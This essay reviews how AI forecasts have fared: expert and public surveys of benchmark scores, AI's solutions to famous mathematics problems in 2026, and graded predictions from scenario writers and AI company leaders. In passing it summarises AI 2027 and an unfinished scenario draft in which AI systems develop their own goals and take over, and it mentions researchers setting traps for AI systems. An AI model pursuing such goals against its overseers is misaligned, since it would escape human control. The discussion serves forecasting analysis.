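In the tournaments of 2021 and 2022, many forecasters underestimated language models partly because they hadn't kept up with the news. Two later projects asked similar questions of people with more reason to keep up. AI Digest surveyed people who follow AI closely, and their median forecasts of 2025 test scores were mostly good. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys prominent experts every month, and their forecasts of test scores have so far been too low. Hardly anyone, in or outside these projects, expected AI to solve some of the most famous open problems in mathematics by the end of 2026.

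### AI Digest's survey for 2025

AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, ran the survey with the AI Futures Project, which publishes AI forecasts and scenarios. In *AI 2025 Forecasts*, Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) write that they kept it open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and recruited 421 people through social media, a mailing list and their own contacts. Epoch AI found that 73% of respondents had professional or academic experience of AI, though four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, 17 years earlier than the combined forecast of the AI researchers surveyed in 2023. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that HLMI would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

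Five of the questions asked for the best score that any AI system would reach on a benchmark by the end of 2025.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine learning problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real faults in Python programs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Tasks from professional hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
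| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer desktop | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics problems with checkable answers | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

A score of 0 on RE-Bench matches the code the system starts with, and a score of 1 matches an expert's solution. The score of 1.13 comes from a model that attempted only five of the seven problems, and Epoch AI thinks other models might have done better.

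The forecasts were much closer than those for the first year of Jacob Steinhardt's contest. Only the Cybench forecast was badly wrong, and part of that error came from the survey form. It gave the best score so far as 35%, because the organisers didn't know that a US government institute had already measured 45%. If the respondents had started from 45% and expected the same gain, they would have forecast 72%, halving the error. Epoch AI also attributes the error to some respondents judging by how hard the test seemed instead of extending the trend, and to many expecting AI companies to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test.

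The median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high. Some respondents reasoned that scores usually rise quickly once they pass the middle of the scale, and that companies were training their models specifically for this test. Epoch AI finds these arguments sound and is slightly puzzled that the score stopped near 81%. The reason may have been chance, or that the remaining problems were unusually hard. Together, all the models Epoch AI has run on the test have solved only 87% of the problems.

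### Why this group did well

The FrontierMath forecast was almost exactly right, but it's less impressive than it looks. In late December 2024, while the survey was open, OpenAI announced a model called o3 that scored about 24%. People who had already answered had given a lower median forecast for the end of 2025, so AI exceeded their forecast before 2025 began. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, 138 of the 413 ranked forecasters answered before the announcement and 275 after it, so the overall median mostly reflects people who had seen o3's score.

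The later respondents still had to judge how far the score would rise from 24%, and they judged it well. But people with the same interests and much the same knowledge had been badly wrong about the same test only weeks earlier, before the announcement. Knowing about one new model can therefore help a forecaster more than general expertise, and forecasts made just before such a model is released can go out of date within weeks.

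The short horizon also helped, since all the questions were about the next twelve months. The organisers gave respondents the current scores and details of how skilled people performed. For example, computer science students complete about 72% of the OSWorld tasks, so a forecast of 60% meant that AI would close most of the gap with them in a year, and it actually closed the whole gap.

Epoch AI found that respondents who expected HLMI after 2030 did just as well on the survey as those who expected it sooner, so the survey gives no reason to prefer the earlier dates. People can agree on next year's test scores and still disagree about how much the scores matter. The respondents' good record on test scores therefore doesn't show that they were right about HLMI, although the AI Futures Project observes that, taken naively, accurate benchmark forecasts from people with a median date of 2030 suggest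 that the world is roughly on track for 2030.

The respondents were less accurate when the outcome depended on decisions as well as test results. They estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models could be. The median estimates were 60% for hacking, 65% for acting autonomously, and 30% for helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Epoch AI counts all three as having happened, which gives a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. However, Binksmith and colleagues had expected to leave the weapons question unresolved because OpenAI changed its rating system partway through the year. Without that question, the score improves to 0.14. The respondents also underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half.

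AI Digest and the AI Futures Project launched a second survey for 2026, which closed on 25 January. Its questions resolve at the end of December 2026, so the forecasts have no final scores yet. One question is about the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. In March 2026, traders on Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* thought a score between 170 and 175 was most likely, and their median was about 172. The index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. If that rate continued, the index would reach about 169 by the end of 2026, based on Epoch AI's figures. The traders therefore expected progress to speed up slightly, whereas few forecasters had expected a speed-up a year earlier.

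### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament on existential risk, started a forecasting panel called LEAP in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its 339 experts, who were chosen because policymakers would be likely to consult them: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions.

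Each month the panel gets new questions with outcomes that can be checked. For most quantities, panellists give a median forecast and a range that should contain the outcome half the time. They also explain their reasoning. The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the early surveys. The same people stay on the panel, so the institute can see whether they change their minds.

Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers gave much the same forecasts as groups, but individuals differed. Murphy and colleagues estimate that about half of the spread in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and half from each person's own uncertainty. Experts and superforecasters mostly agreed, and where they differed, the experts expected slightly faster progress. The public generally expected less progress.

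The institute misreported one of its most prominent results. Murphy and colleagues first wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world of 2030 would best match a "rapid" scenario, in which AI outperforms any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. But the experts had estimated what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose that scenario at the end of 2030. Someone who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects a quarter of the panel to call it rapid, should answer 25%. Under the original wording, that answer would have been presented as a 25% chance of rapid progress.

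Critics pointed this out in November 2025, and by early December the institute had corrected the text to say that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. But at least one superforecaster on the panel admitted answering with a probability instead, and others probably did the same, so nobody can tell what the 23% measures. The institute chose the odd wording because it can score a prediction about a future vote but not an opinion about whether progress was "rapid". Most of LEAP's other questions are about measurable quantities and don't have this problem.

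### How the panel's forecasts have done

Several of the measurable quantities have already reached or passed the levels that the panel expected years later.

| Measure | Median expert's forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 75% by the end of 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) score | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's task time horizon, at 80% success | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |

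Only 23% of the experts had expected the FrontierMath score to reach 90% by 2030, and the public's median forecast for that year was 50%. The figures for late 2025 and September 2026 come from Todd, a writer on AI who is also on the panel. Todd had forecast a higher score for 2030 than most panellists did, but his forecast for the end of 2026 was 32%, and AI passed that a year early.

Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the panel forecast AI systems' scores on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, the level the median expert had expected in 2030. The set contained only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. When the panel answered, the leading models had each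 solved one problem, but together they had solved three different ones. A careful forecaster could have seen that a single model would soon combine those abilities. Each problem is worth nearly seven percentage points, so luck can move the score a lot, but not from 14% to 53%.

The third measure is the task time horizon from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. It is the length of software task that a model completes at a given success rate, measured by the hours a skilled person would need. In a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the panel forecast the longest horizon at 80% success by the end of the year. The record was then 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that on 8 May METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This gain was most of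 the progress that the experts had expected by December. Todd had separately predicted six hours and in October thought that this was on track.

The panel's longer-range forecast on the same measure now looks much too slow. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the horizon would reach eight hours by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037. Going from 3.1 hours to eight takes less than one and a half doublings, so the horizon would reach eight hours in the middle of 2030 if it doubled only about once every three years. It had just doubled while the survey was open. One jump is weak evidence of a trend, but progress would have to slow sharply for the experts' date to be right.

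The superforecasters predicted faster progress than the domain experts on this question, whereas in the 2022 tournament they predicted slower progress on every AI result. This fits the institute's finding that the two groups now mostly agree. It also makes it harder to say that either kind of forecaster is better at forecasting AI.

### The panel's dates for AGI

In the same survey, panellists estimated when more than half of them would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as a person. This definition is easier to meet than the one for HLMI because it excludes physical work and allows the machine to cost more.

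The median expert gave an 80% chance of such agreement before 2100. Assuming agreement by then, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

People who quote 2050 often omit that the date is conditional. Multiplying the conditional probabilities by 80% gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. That puts the experts' overall 50% point in the late 2050s, several years after the headline date. These figures are approximate because they combine the medians of separate answers.

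These dates can't show how far the panel had changed its mind about AGI, because the institute repeated a different question. In the summer of 2025, it had asked how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. The scale puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's average hardly changed. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one point of their first answer.

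The same people answered both times, so this is a real change of mind, but it's a small one given that AI overtook their 2030 forecast for hard programming problems during those nine months. Perhaps they thought that the scores had little to do with AI's effect on society, and the AI Digest results suggest that this is reasonable. Still, when the panel's forecasts of test scores have been wrong, they have always been too low, so its AGI dates are more likely to be too late than too early. We can't use those errors to estimate how far off the dates are, because AGI requires good performance in every office job and no test measures that.

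### Two reasons the forecasts were too low

Todd examined his own forecasts and found two mistakes, which he thinks he had corrected by the end of 2025. Both could explain much of the panel's error.

The first mistake was to expect a fast trend to slow down. Epoch AI's index rose by 14 points a year after the first reasoning models came out, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. In early 2025, only a few months of data were available on the faster trend, and Todd often forecast about 10 points a year, halfway between the two. After two years, a forecast like that is 8 points too low, or about seven months of progress at the faster rate.

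Discounting the recent burst of progress was reasonable at the time, since many short bursts are partly luck. But Farmer and Lafond had found that shocks to a technology's cost tend to persist, which was some reason not to discount it. There was also a specific reason to expect this burst to last, because companies had only begun to use a new way to improve their models.

The other mistake was to treat every percentage point as equally hard to gain. Todd explains that if a score rises at a steady rate on a logarithmic scale, going from 2% to 4% is the same amount of progress as going from 10% to 20%. Someone who reads the scale as linear would expect that same progress to take the score from 10% to only 12%.

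Doubling can't continue up to 100%, so a better version of this rule uses odds, which are the chance of solving a problem divided by the chance of failing. If a model starts at 2% and its odds double at each step, its scores are:

2%, 4%, 8%, 14%, 25%, 40%, 57%, 72%, 84%, 91%

The first three steps add only 12 points, so a forecaster who has seen just those will probably expect the test to last for years. The next four steps add 58 points. Gains shrink again near the top, which is why curves of test scores often look like a stretched letter S.

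This scale would have helped the LEAP experts, but a forecast made with it also depends on the starting point chosen for the trend. Suppose that at the end of 2025 someone wanted to predict the FrontierMath score for September 2026. Since the 2% score of November 2024, the odds had grown about 34-fold in 13 months, and the same rate for another nine months gives 89%. Since o3's 24% in December 2024, the odds had only a little more than doubled in a year, which gives 55%. The actual score was 94%, so a forecaster who started from o3's score would have missed by almost 40 points even with the right scale.

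The rule also fails near the top of some tests. The respondents to AI Digest's survey who overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified were those who expected them to climb the steep part of the curve. Some benchmarks contain faulty problems that no model can be expected to solve, and Epoch AI estimates that 5% to 10% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified are faulty in this way.

### Famous open problems

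Forecasters of benchmark scores can extrapolate from at least a few earlier scores. AI had no record of solving famous open problems until 2026, so forecasts of when it would do so were closer to the guesses made in the 1960s about human-level AI.

The best-known open problems are the seven Millennium Prize problems, which the Clay Mathematics Institute selected in 2000. Mathematicians had solved only one by 2025. In the December 2024 survey of AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a problem of this kind was about 2054. LEAP (2025) used a lower standard, under which AI had only to "substantially assist" in solving one. The median answer from 277 experts in August and September 2025 was a 60% chance by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave a chance above 81%, and another quarter gave one below 30%. Aigazine gives their figure for 2030 as 20%. Todd gave a 7% chance that AI would do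 it by December 2027.

Mathematicians were sceptical too. In March 2025 Daniel Litt, a number theorist at the University of Toronto, bet the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu that AI would not be able to write, without help, a number theory paper as good as those in the *Annals of Mathematics*, a top mathematics journal, by 2030. Litt offered odds of three to one, which made sense for him only if he thought AI's chance of success was below 25%. He conceded in August 2026, more than three years early, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*. No such paper had yet appeared, but OpenAI had just published results on ten open problems, and Litt expected to lose very soon.

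According to Plus Maths' *AI versus mathematics?*, it became clear around the middle of May 2026 that AI could solve some of the hardest problems in existence. In September, OpenAI announced that its agents had found a solution to the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. The agents took 88 hours to reach their proposed solution, according to *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?* (Awan, 2026). On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's internal Claude models.

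On 6 October OpenAI released 372 papers on open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of them solved the problem completely and another 27% solved special cases. About 42% came with a complete, computer-checked proof. OpenAI later withdrew three of the proofs and repaired 14, which is normal in advanced mathematics. Some of the results startled even specialists. The mathematician Tim Santens said in *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that he had thought of one of them, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, as "complete science fiction". The full hypothesis was resolved about six weeks later.

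djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted how many of the top 100 people or AI had resolved. In the six months to early December 2026 the number was 32, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a full year was four. A forecaster who assumed that mathematics would continue at its record pace would have expected two in six months.

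The count also shows that, contrary to one objection, AI does more than search for counterexamples, which can be easier than proving a general statement. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the previous decade. Leech and colleagues found a similar share, 21%, in OpenAI's release.

The same few generations of models produced most of the results, so these aren't 32 separate forecasting failures. But the median researcher in 2024 was 28 years too late on an event that happened less than two years after the survey.

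Whether a forecast was wrong depends partly on how the question was worded. In June 2026, the median forecast from the 17 people who had answered Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) was December 2035. That question requires the system to work independently and a journal to publish the proof after peer review. The Navier–Stokes result set off an argument about how much of the credit belonged to earlier human research, and Alpöge worked on the Riemann hypothesis alongside the models. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis easily meets LEAP's standard of substantial assistance, but a strict reader could keep the Metaculus question open for some time.

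### Who saw it coming, and why others didn't

Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, as one of the few who predicted the progress in mathematics. Schmidt made the forecast in July 2025, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about AI, dismissed it as "pure fantasy". Besiroglu was also right to take his bet. But one correct forecast doesn't establish a track record, and Besiroglu needed only to think the chance was above 25%. Even the most confident quarter of LEAP's experts had been answering a question about 2040.

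Most other forecasters gave answers close to what the history of human mathematics suggests. One Millennium problem solved in 25 years is a rate of about 4% a year, and the LEAP experts' 20% by 2030 works out to about the same. In the summer of 2026, when AI was already solving hard problems every few weeks, top human and AI forecasters still gave only a 5% chance for that year. A rate like this is a sensible baseline if nothing important has changed, but AI was now solving problems too, and the record of human mathematicians was little guide to what it could do.

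Forecasters would have done better to separate the chance of solving a particular problem from the chance of solving any. OpenAI posed about 4,000 major problems to its model and got papers on 372, a success rate of 9%, or about 6% counting only complete solutions. Anyone considering a single problem would have been right to expect failure. But Leech and colleagues put the average cost of a result at very roughly $100 to $1,000, so a company can afford to try thousands of problems and publish the successes. No human mathematician can work that way, and forecasters who pictured a mathematician spending years on one chosen problem would have overlooked how many problems a model can try.

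Todd had expected a larger gap between problems with known answers, such as those in FrontierMath, and problems that need a new idea. Armstrong and colleagues had made the same distinction in 2014 between "grind" and "insight", with the Riemann hypothesis as their example of insight. Forecasters had good reason to expect this gap, because high test scores often don't carry over to real work, but in mathematics they did within months. One likely reason is that a proof, like a test answer, is either right or wrong, and a computer can often check it.

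Litt explains that he expected the models to do mathematics more as people do. In 2025 they already contained far more knowledge than any mathematician had, and a person with that knowledge would almost certainly have been producing excellent research. He concluded that the models lacked some necessary abilities. Some of these turned out to be easy to add, and others were unnecessary because the models' superhuman strengths could substitute for them. He had also assumed that a model able to write one *Annals* paper could write any other, which in August 2026 he thought was untrue.

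Many people had treated a famous proof as a sign that AI was about to overtake humans at everything. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical computer science colleagues would have agreed that the time to panic would be when AI solved Millennium problems. The researchers' median of 2054 fits this view, since it's seven years later than the 2023 survey's date for machines that do every task. If respondents had thought of mathematics as a separate skill, with clear rules and answers a computer can check, they would have had a reason to put it much earlier than wiring a house.

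## Predictions by scenario writers and AI company leaders

Tournaments and panels put the same questions to everyone and score all the answers. Scenario writers and company leaders choose what to predict and how precisely to word it, and they sometimes grade the results themselves. A scenario is at least a written story with dates, so anyone can check all of it, including the misses. Company leaders mostly make their predictions in interviews and speeches, and nobody has a complete list.

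### "What 2026 Looks Like"

In August 2021, fifteen months before ChatGPT came out, Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, published *What 2026 looks like*, a story about the next five years of AI. He wrote a history of 2022, then wrote 2023 as if that history were fact, and continued this way to 2026. Errors build up from year to year with this method, and he expected the real world to "diverge quickly" from the story.

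| Year | Kokotajlo's claim in 2021 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Companies turn language models into chatbots that are fun but erratic | Right |
| 2023 | Revenue covers training costs "within a year or so" | Right |
| 2024 | The largest training run uses about 5 × 10²⁵ operations | About right |
| 2024 | New factories start to ease the chip shortage | Wrong, the shortage got worse |
| 2024 | AI-driven propaganda pervades American politics online | Little sign of it |
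| 2025 | Developers let models run longer before answering, instead of making them bigger | Right |
| 2025 | AI plays the board game Diplomacy as well as experts | Happened in 2022, by a different method |
| 2026 | AI assistants finally do serious economic work | Right |
| 2026 | Hundreds of millions of people regularly talk to chatbots | Right, and now over a billion |
| 2026 | The internet divides into separate ideological territories | Wrong |

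Spicer (2025), in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far*, graded Kokotajlo's predictions for 2022 to 2024. Of 35 predictions, 19 were completely right, nine were ambiguous or partly right, and seven were wrong. (Spicer's printed totals for the last two groups are each one too low.) The share that was completely right fell from seven of nine for 2022 to seven of 16 for 2024. Spicer spent about an hour on the grading and went mostly by intuition. Spicer also changed several scores after showing them to Eli Lifland, who was then working with Kokotajlo on a new scenario, so the evaluation is only loosely independent.

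Graders can also disagree about the same claim. Spicer thought one of the most impressive predictions was that nobody would train a "substantially bigger" model in 2024. *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), an interview in which Kokotajlo reviews his own story, counts it as a miss because companies did train some bigger models that year.

Both reviews found the technical claims more accurate than the social ones. Kokotajlo told Collier that he had asked what the obvious next step was for existing technology. A model that predicts text can become a chatbot. A chatbot that writes notes to itself can reason through a problem, and several of these can check each other's work. He also projected that spending on training would keep rising. He predicted all of these steps in the right order, though he thinks he was lucky to get the exact years right.

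He used much the same method for politics, and it failed. In 2021 he thought that many technology companies leaned left and moderated discussion accordingly. He assumed that they would soon use AI to do more of this, and that conservatives would respond by building their own internet. Instead the companies moderated less, and some changed sides. On propaganda he says "I basically missed this", but adds that the effect could be as large as he predicted without anyone having noticed. That may be true, but his prediction shouldn't count as correct if nobody can check it.

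The split has exceptions. Kokotajlo correctly expected that AI would not yet have visibly raised economic growth by 2026, and that researchers would set traps for AI systems and then argue about what the results meant. He was wrong about chip factories, which are part of the physical world. But none of his technical predictions was as far off as his prediction of ideological territories.

People know this story because it turned out well, and the executives' memos that Dan Luu admired have the same selection problem. Kokotajlo wrote it for a workshop on such stories, and nobody has graded a full set of them. The graded years were also the less dramatic part of the story. He later wrote that his median date for AGI in 2021 had been about 2029, and that AI takes over in his unfinished draft for 2027. His next predictions are a fairer test, because readers were already paying attention when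 he made them.

### AI 2027

Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022, later left, and founded the AI Futures Project. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) tells the story of a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over its programming early in 2027 and then its research. By the end of that year the systems are superintelligent, meaning far more capable than people. The story has two endings, one in which the company slows down and one in which it races on.

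In AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of a podcast on AI safety research, Lifland explains that he and his co-authors chose what they thought most likely for the scenario's main points, such as timing and government involvement, but then had to fill in details they knew were improbable. He recalls giving a probability of perhaps 10% or 20% to the particular goals that the AI systems develop in the story.

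| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| AI agents appear in mid-2025 but struggle to win widespread use | Right |
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| An AI company is worth $500 billion by June 2025 | OpenAI, by October 2025 |
| The leading company is 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | 0 to 2 months |
| AI automates much of coding in early 2026 | Right |
| The best Chinese models are about six months behind in 2026 | About four months |
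| China combines its AI projects by mid-2026 | Has not happened |

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) published their own grades in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, estimating how fast each quantity had moved compared with the story. As a rough example, the story allowed about two months from publication for a company to reach a $500 billion valuation, and OpenAI took about six, so events moved at about a third of the predicted pace. Revenue was slightly ahead of the story.

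Lifland and Kokotajlo put the overall pace at about 65% of what was predicted, but the figure depends on the averaging method because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. Counting each prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, while averaging by category first gives 58% to 66%. They preferred the second method, which makes the predictions look less accurate.

By August 2026 they had raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Part of the increase may come from a change in measures. They had dropped the older predictions, including the slow programming test, but also some about computing power that were mostly on pace, so the net effect is unclear. Their largest error was in predicting how prominent AI would be in public opinion, though they wonder whether they chose a bad survey question to measure it.

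A single figure for the pace also doesn't show which predictions matter most to the story. OpenBrain reaches superintelligence because AI speeds up its research, and on that measure events were far behind the scenario at the end of 2025. The authors then put the speed-up at about the level they had originally estimated for the start of the year, partly because they had since lowered that earlier estimate.

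Early agreement can also be misleading when a forecast curves upwards. The story's timing came partly from a model of METR's task time horizon. At the end of 2025, the horizon at 80% success was almost exactly on the model's path. But by the end of 2026, that path reaches about three working weeks, or 120 hours. Reaching that level from May's record of 3.1 hours would take more than five doublings, or one about every six weeks. Even if the horizon reaches the six hours that Todd predicted, the model's forecast will be 20 times too high. Tasks this long are hard to measure, but that difficulty can't explain so large a gap.

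### Critics of the model

The steepness comes from the substantial weight the authors gave to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the last. Under ordinary exponential growth, every doubling takes the same time. Critics attacked the superexponential assumption soon after publication. If the first doubling takes five months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, even infinitely many doublings take only 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50 months. The forecast then reaches any required level within about four years, however high that level is, so estimating the level carefully makes little difference to the date.

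In June 2025 a critic writing as titotal examined the model and its code. The authors replied that some superexponential growth was still plausible, because a worker who can do month-long tasks has most of the skills needed for year-long ones. But they withdrew one of their arguments for it and conceded that a graph they had shared widely did not show a typical path from their model. The error also affects the grading, because the progress of METR's time horizon in 2025 was 104% of the pace on the model's central path but only 66% of the pace on the mistaken graph.

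Lifland had never fully trusted the model. It predicted a superhuman programmer in December 2028, but he had moved his own median to 2030 to allow for undiscovered mistakes. By August 2026 he thought 2030 looked more accurate. The authors have since built a new model that can also use programmers' reported speed-up and company revenue instead of time horizons.

### How the authors' dates moved

The title led many readers to think the authors were sure of 2027, though Astral Codex Ten's blog post announcing the scenario, *Introducing AI 2027*, has the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". In November 2025 the authors added a note saying that 2027 had been their most likely single year and that their medians were later. For example, if someone gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and the rest later or never, the most likely year is 2027, but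 the median is 2029, when the total first passes 50%.

AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) says that the *Guardian* and other newspapers exaggerated the change by comparing the old most likely year with the new medians. It lists Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians over the years for AGI, meaning AI at least as good as top experts at virtually every cognitive task. The last row applies the shift of about a year and a half reported in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

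| When | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | No record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| Late 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Lifland had taken part in Jacob Steinhardt's contest, and the surprising test scores of 2022 were one reason he moved his forecast from 2060 to 2050. He and Kokotajlo both pushed their forecasts later during 2025, when events were running behind the scenario. They moved them earlier in the spring of 2026 because METR's time horizon was doubling faster than they had thought and because Anthropic's new model, Claude Opus 4.6, impressed Kokotajlo.

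The sharpest change came in November 2026, when METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) reports a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8, and results from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR changed its assumptions about how hard the tests were. METR also guessed that AI now accounted for around 80% of the extra speed. The public report leaves out the specific evidence against one rival explanation, that computing power grew faster.

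Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI progress was about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been (roughly 1 + 0.8 × 0.9). That put AI's contribution five months ahead of the scenario. They all now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than give up the AI. They put the chance of AI that beats top experts at almost everything before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

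Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. If METR's estimate is right, they had good reason to change their minds. But METR said it would not be surprised by a figure as low as 1.3, which, with the same 80% share, would make AI's contribution only about 1.24. The model would then have been much less wrong, and they would have less reason to abandon its later dates. Kokotajlo and his co-authors also support the new date with several other simple extrapolations, which give results from July 2027 to mid-2028. Some of these rely on Anthropic's own reports of how much AI helps its staff, so together they support the date less than their number suggests.

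The authors deserve credit for revising their dates both earlier and later and for publishing every revision. They have also done well on short-range questions, though that is weak evidence that they can predict the date of AGI. In AI Digest's survey for 2025, Thomas Larsen, another co-author, came 16th of 413 forecasters and Kokotajlo 41st, although their colleague Lifland chose the scoring method and resolved the questions. Since August 2026 the authors' dates have assumed that AI development goes as fast as technically possible. If governments or companies slow it down, nobody will be able to tell whether the dates were right.

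### Amodei's 90%

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the most disputed prediction by a company leader in March 2025. According to ITPro's *Anthropic Labs chief Mike Krieger claims Claude is essentially writing itself*, he said that AI would be "writing 90% of the code" in "three to six months", and that in 12 months "we may be in a world" where it wrote essentially all of it. He didn't specify whose code he meant. The six months ended in September 2025.

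| Whose code | Evidence | 90% by September 2025? |
|---|---|---|
| All code in use | An estimate of 20% to 25% in late 2025 | No |
| Anthropic's | Over 80% in May 2026, over 90% in September 2026 | Probably not |
| Some engineers' own | One at Anthropic had written none by hand since about November 2025 | Possibly |

Amodei's prediction failed badly as a claim about all programmers. The Information asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to grade it, and Claude gave Amodei an F. A chatbot's estimate from industry surveys is poor evidence of the exact share, but no plausible estimate for that date comes near 90%.

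In October 2025 Amodei defended a narrower version of the prediction, saying it was "absolutely true now" within Anthropic and a number of companies it works with, as quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code*. Ryan Greenblatt doubted that this was true even of Anthropic in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (2025).

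The company's later figures support Greenblatt. According to the Executive Brief's *Anthropic says 80% of its production code is Claude-written*, Anthropic said Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to its products in May 2026. In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic reported that Claude had written over 90% of its code contributions in September. If the two figures measure roughly the same thing, Amodei's prediction came true for his own company about a year after the deadline. His forecast of "essentially all" by March 2026 was also too early, although he committed himself to very little by saying "may".

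Some individuals reached that level sooner. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's coding tool, had written no code himself for more than two months by late January. People can call Amodei right by citing Cherny or wrong by citing code worldwide. The most useful measure for a forecaster is probably Anthropic's own code, because someone counted the share AI wrote. By that measure, Amodei was right about the direction but predicted six months for a change that took eighteen. Writing 90% of the code also doesn't mean doing 90% of the work, since engineers still decide what to build and check the results.

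Anthropic's larger prediction, that "powerful AI" will arrive by early 2027, is still unresolved. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt expects it to have proved clearly wrong by the middle of 2027. He also complains that the company has not made clear how likely it thinks powerful AI is by early 2027. Some of its statements, such as "we expect", suggest a chance above 50%, but others are weaker.

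### Altman and Musk

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" and "materially change the output of companies" that year. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that checks its grades with AI models, counts this as a miss. That seems right for most companies, where agents were slow to gain users in 2025, but harsh for software companies, where coding agents were doing substantial work by the autumn. In the same post Altman wrote that OpenAI was aiming for "superintelligence in the true sense of the word", but he gave no date for this goal, so nobody can grade it.

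Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, wrote in March 2024 that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year". At the end of 2025 the best systems could win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad, but they still failed at many ordinary office tasks. The ledger lists this prediction as a miss too, and this one is harder to dispute.

Only one of the ledger's five settled predictions came true. This is weak evidence about leaders in general, because the site sets out to collect the "loudest" predictions, which leaves out most careful ones.

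### Who came closest

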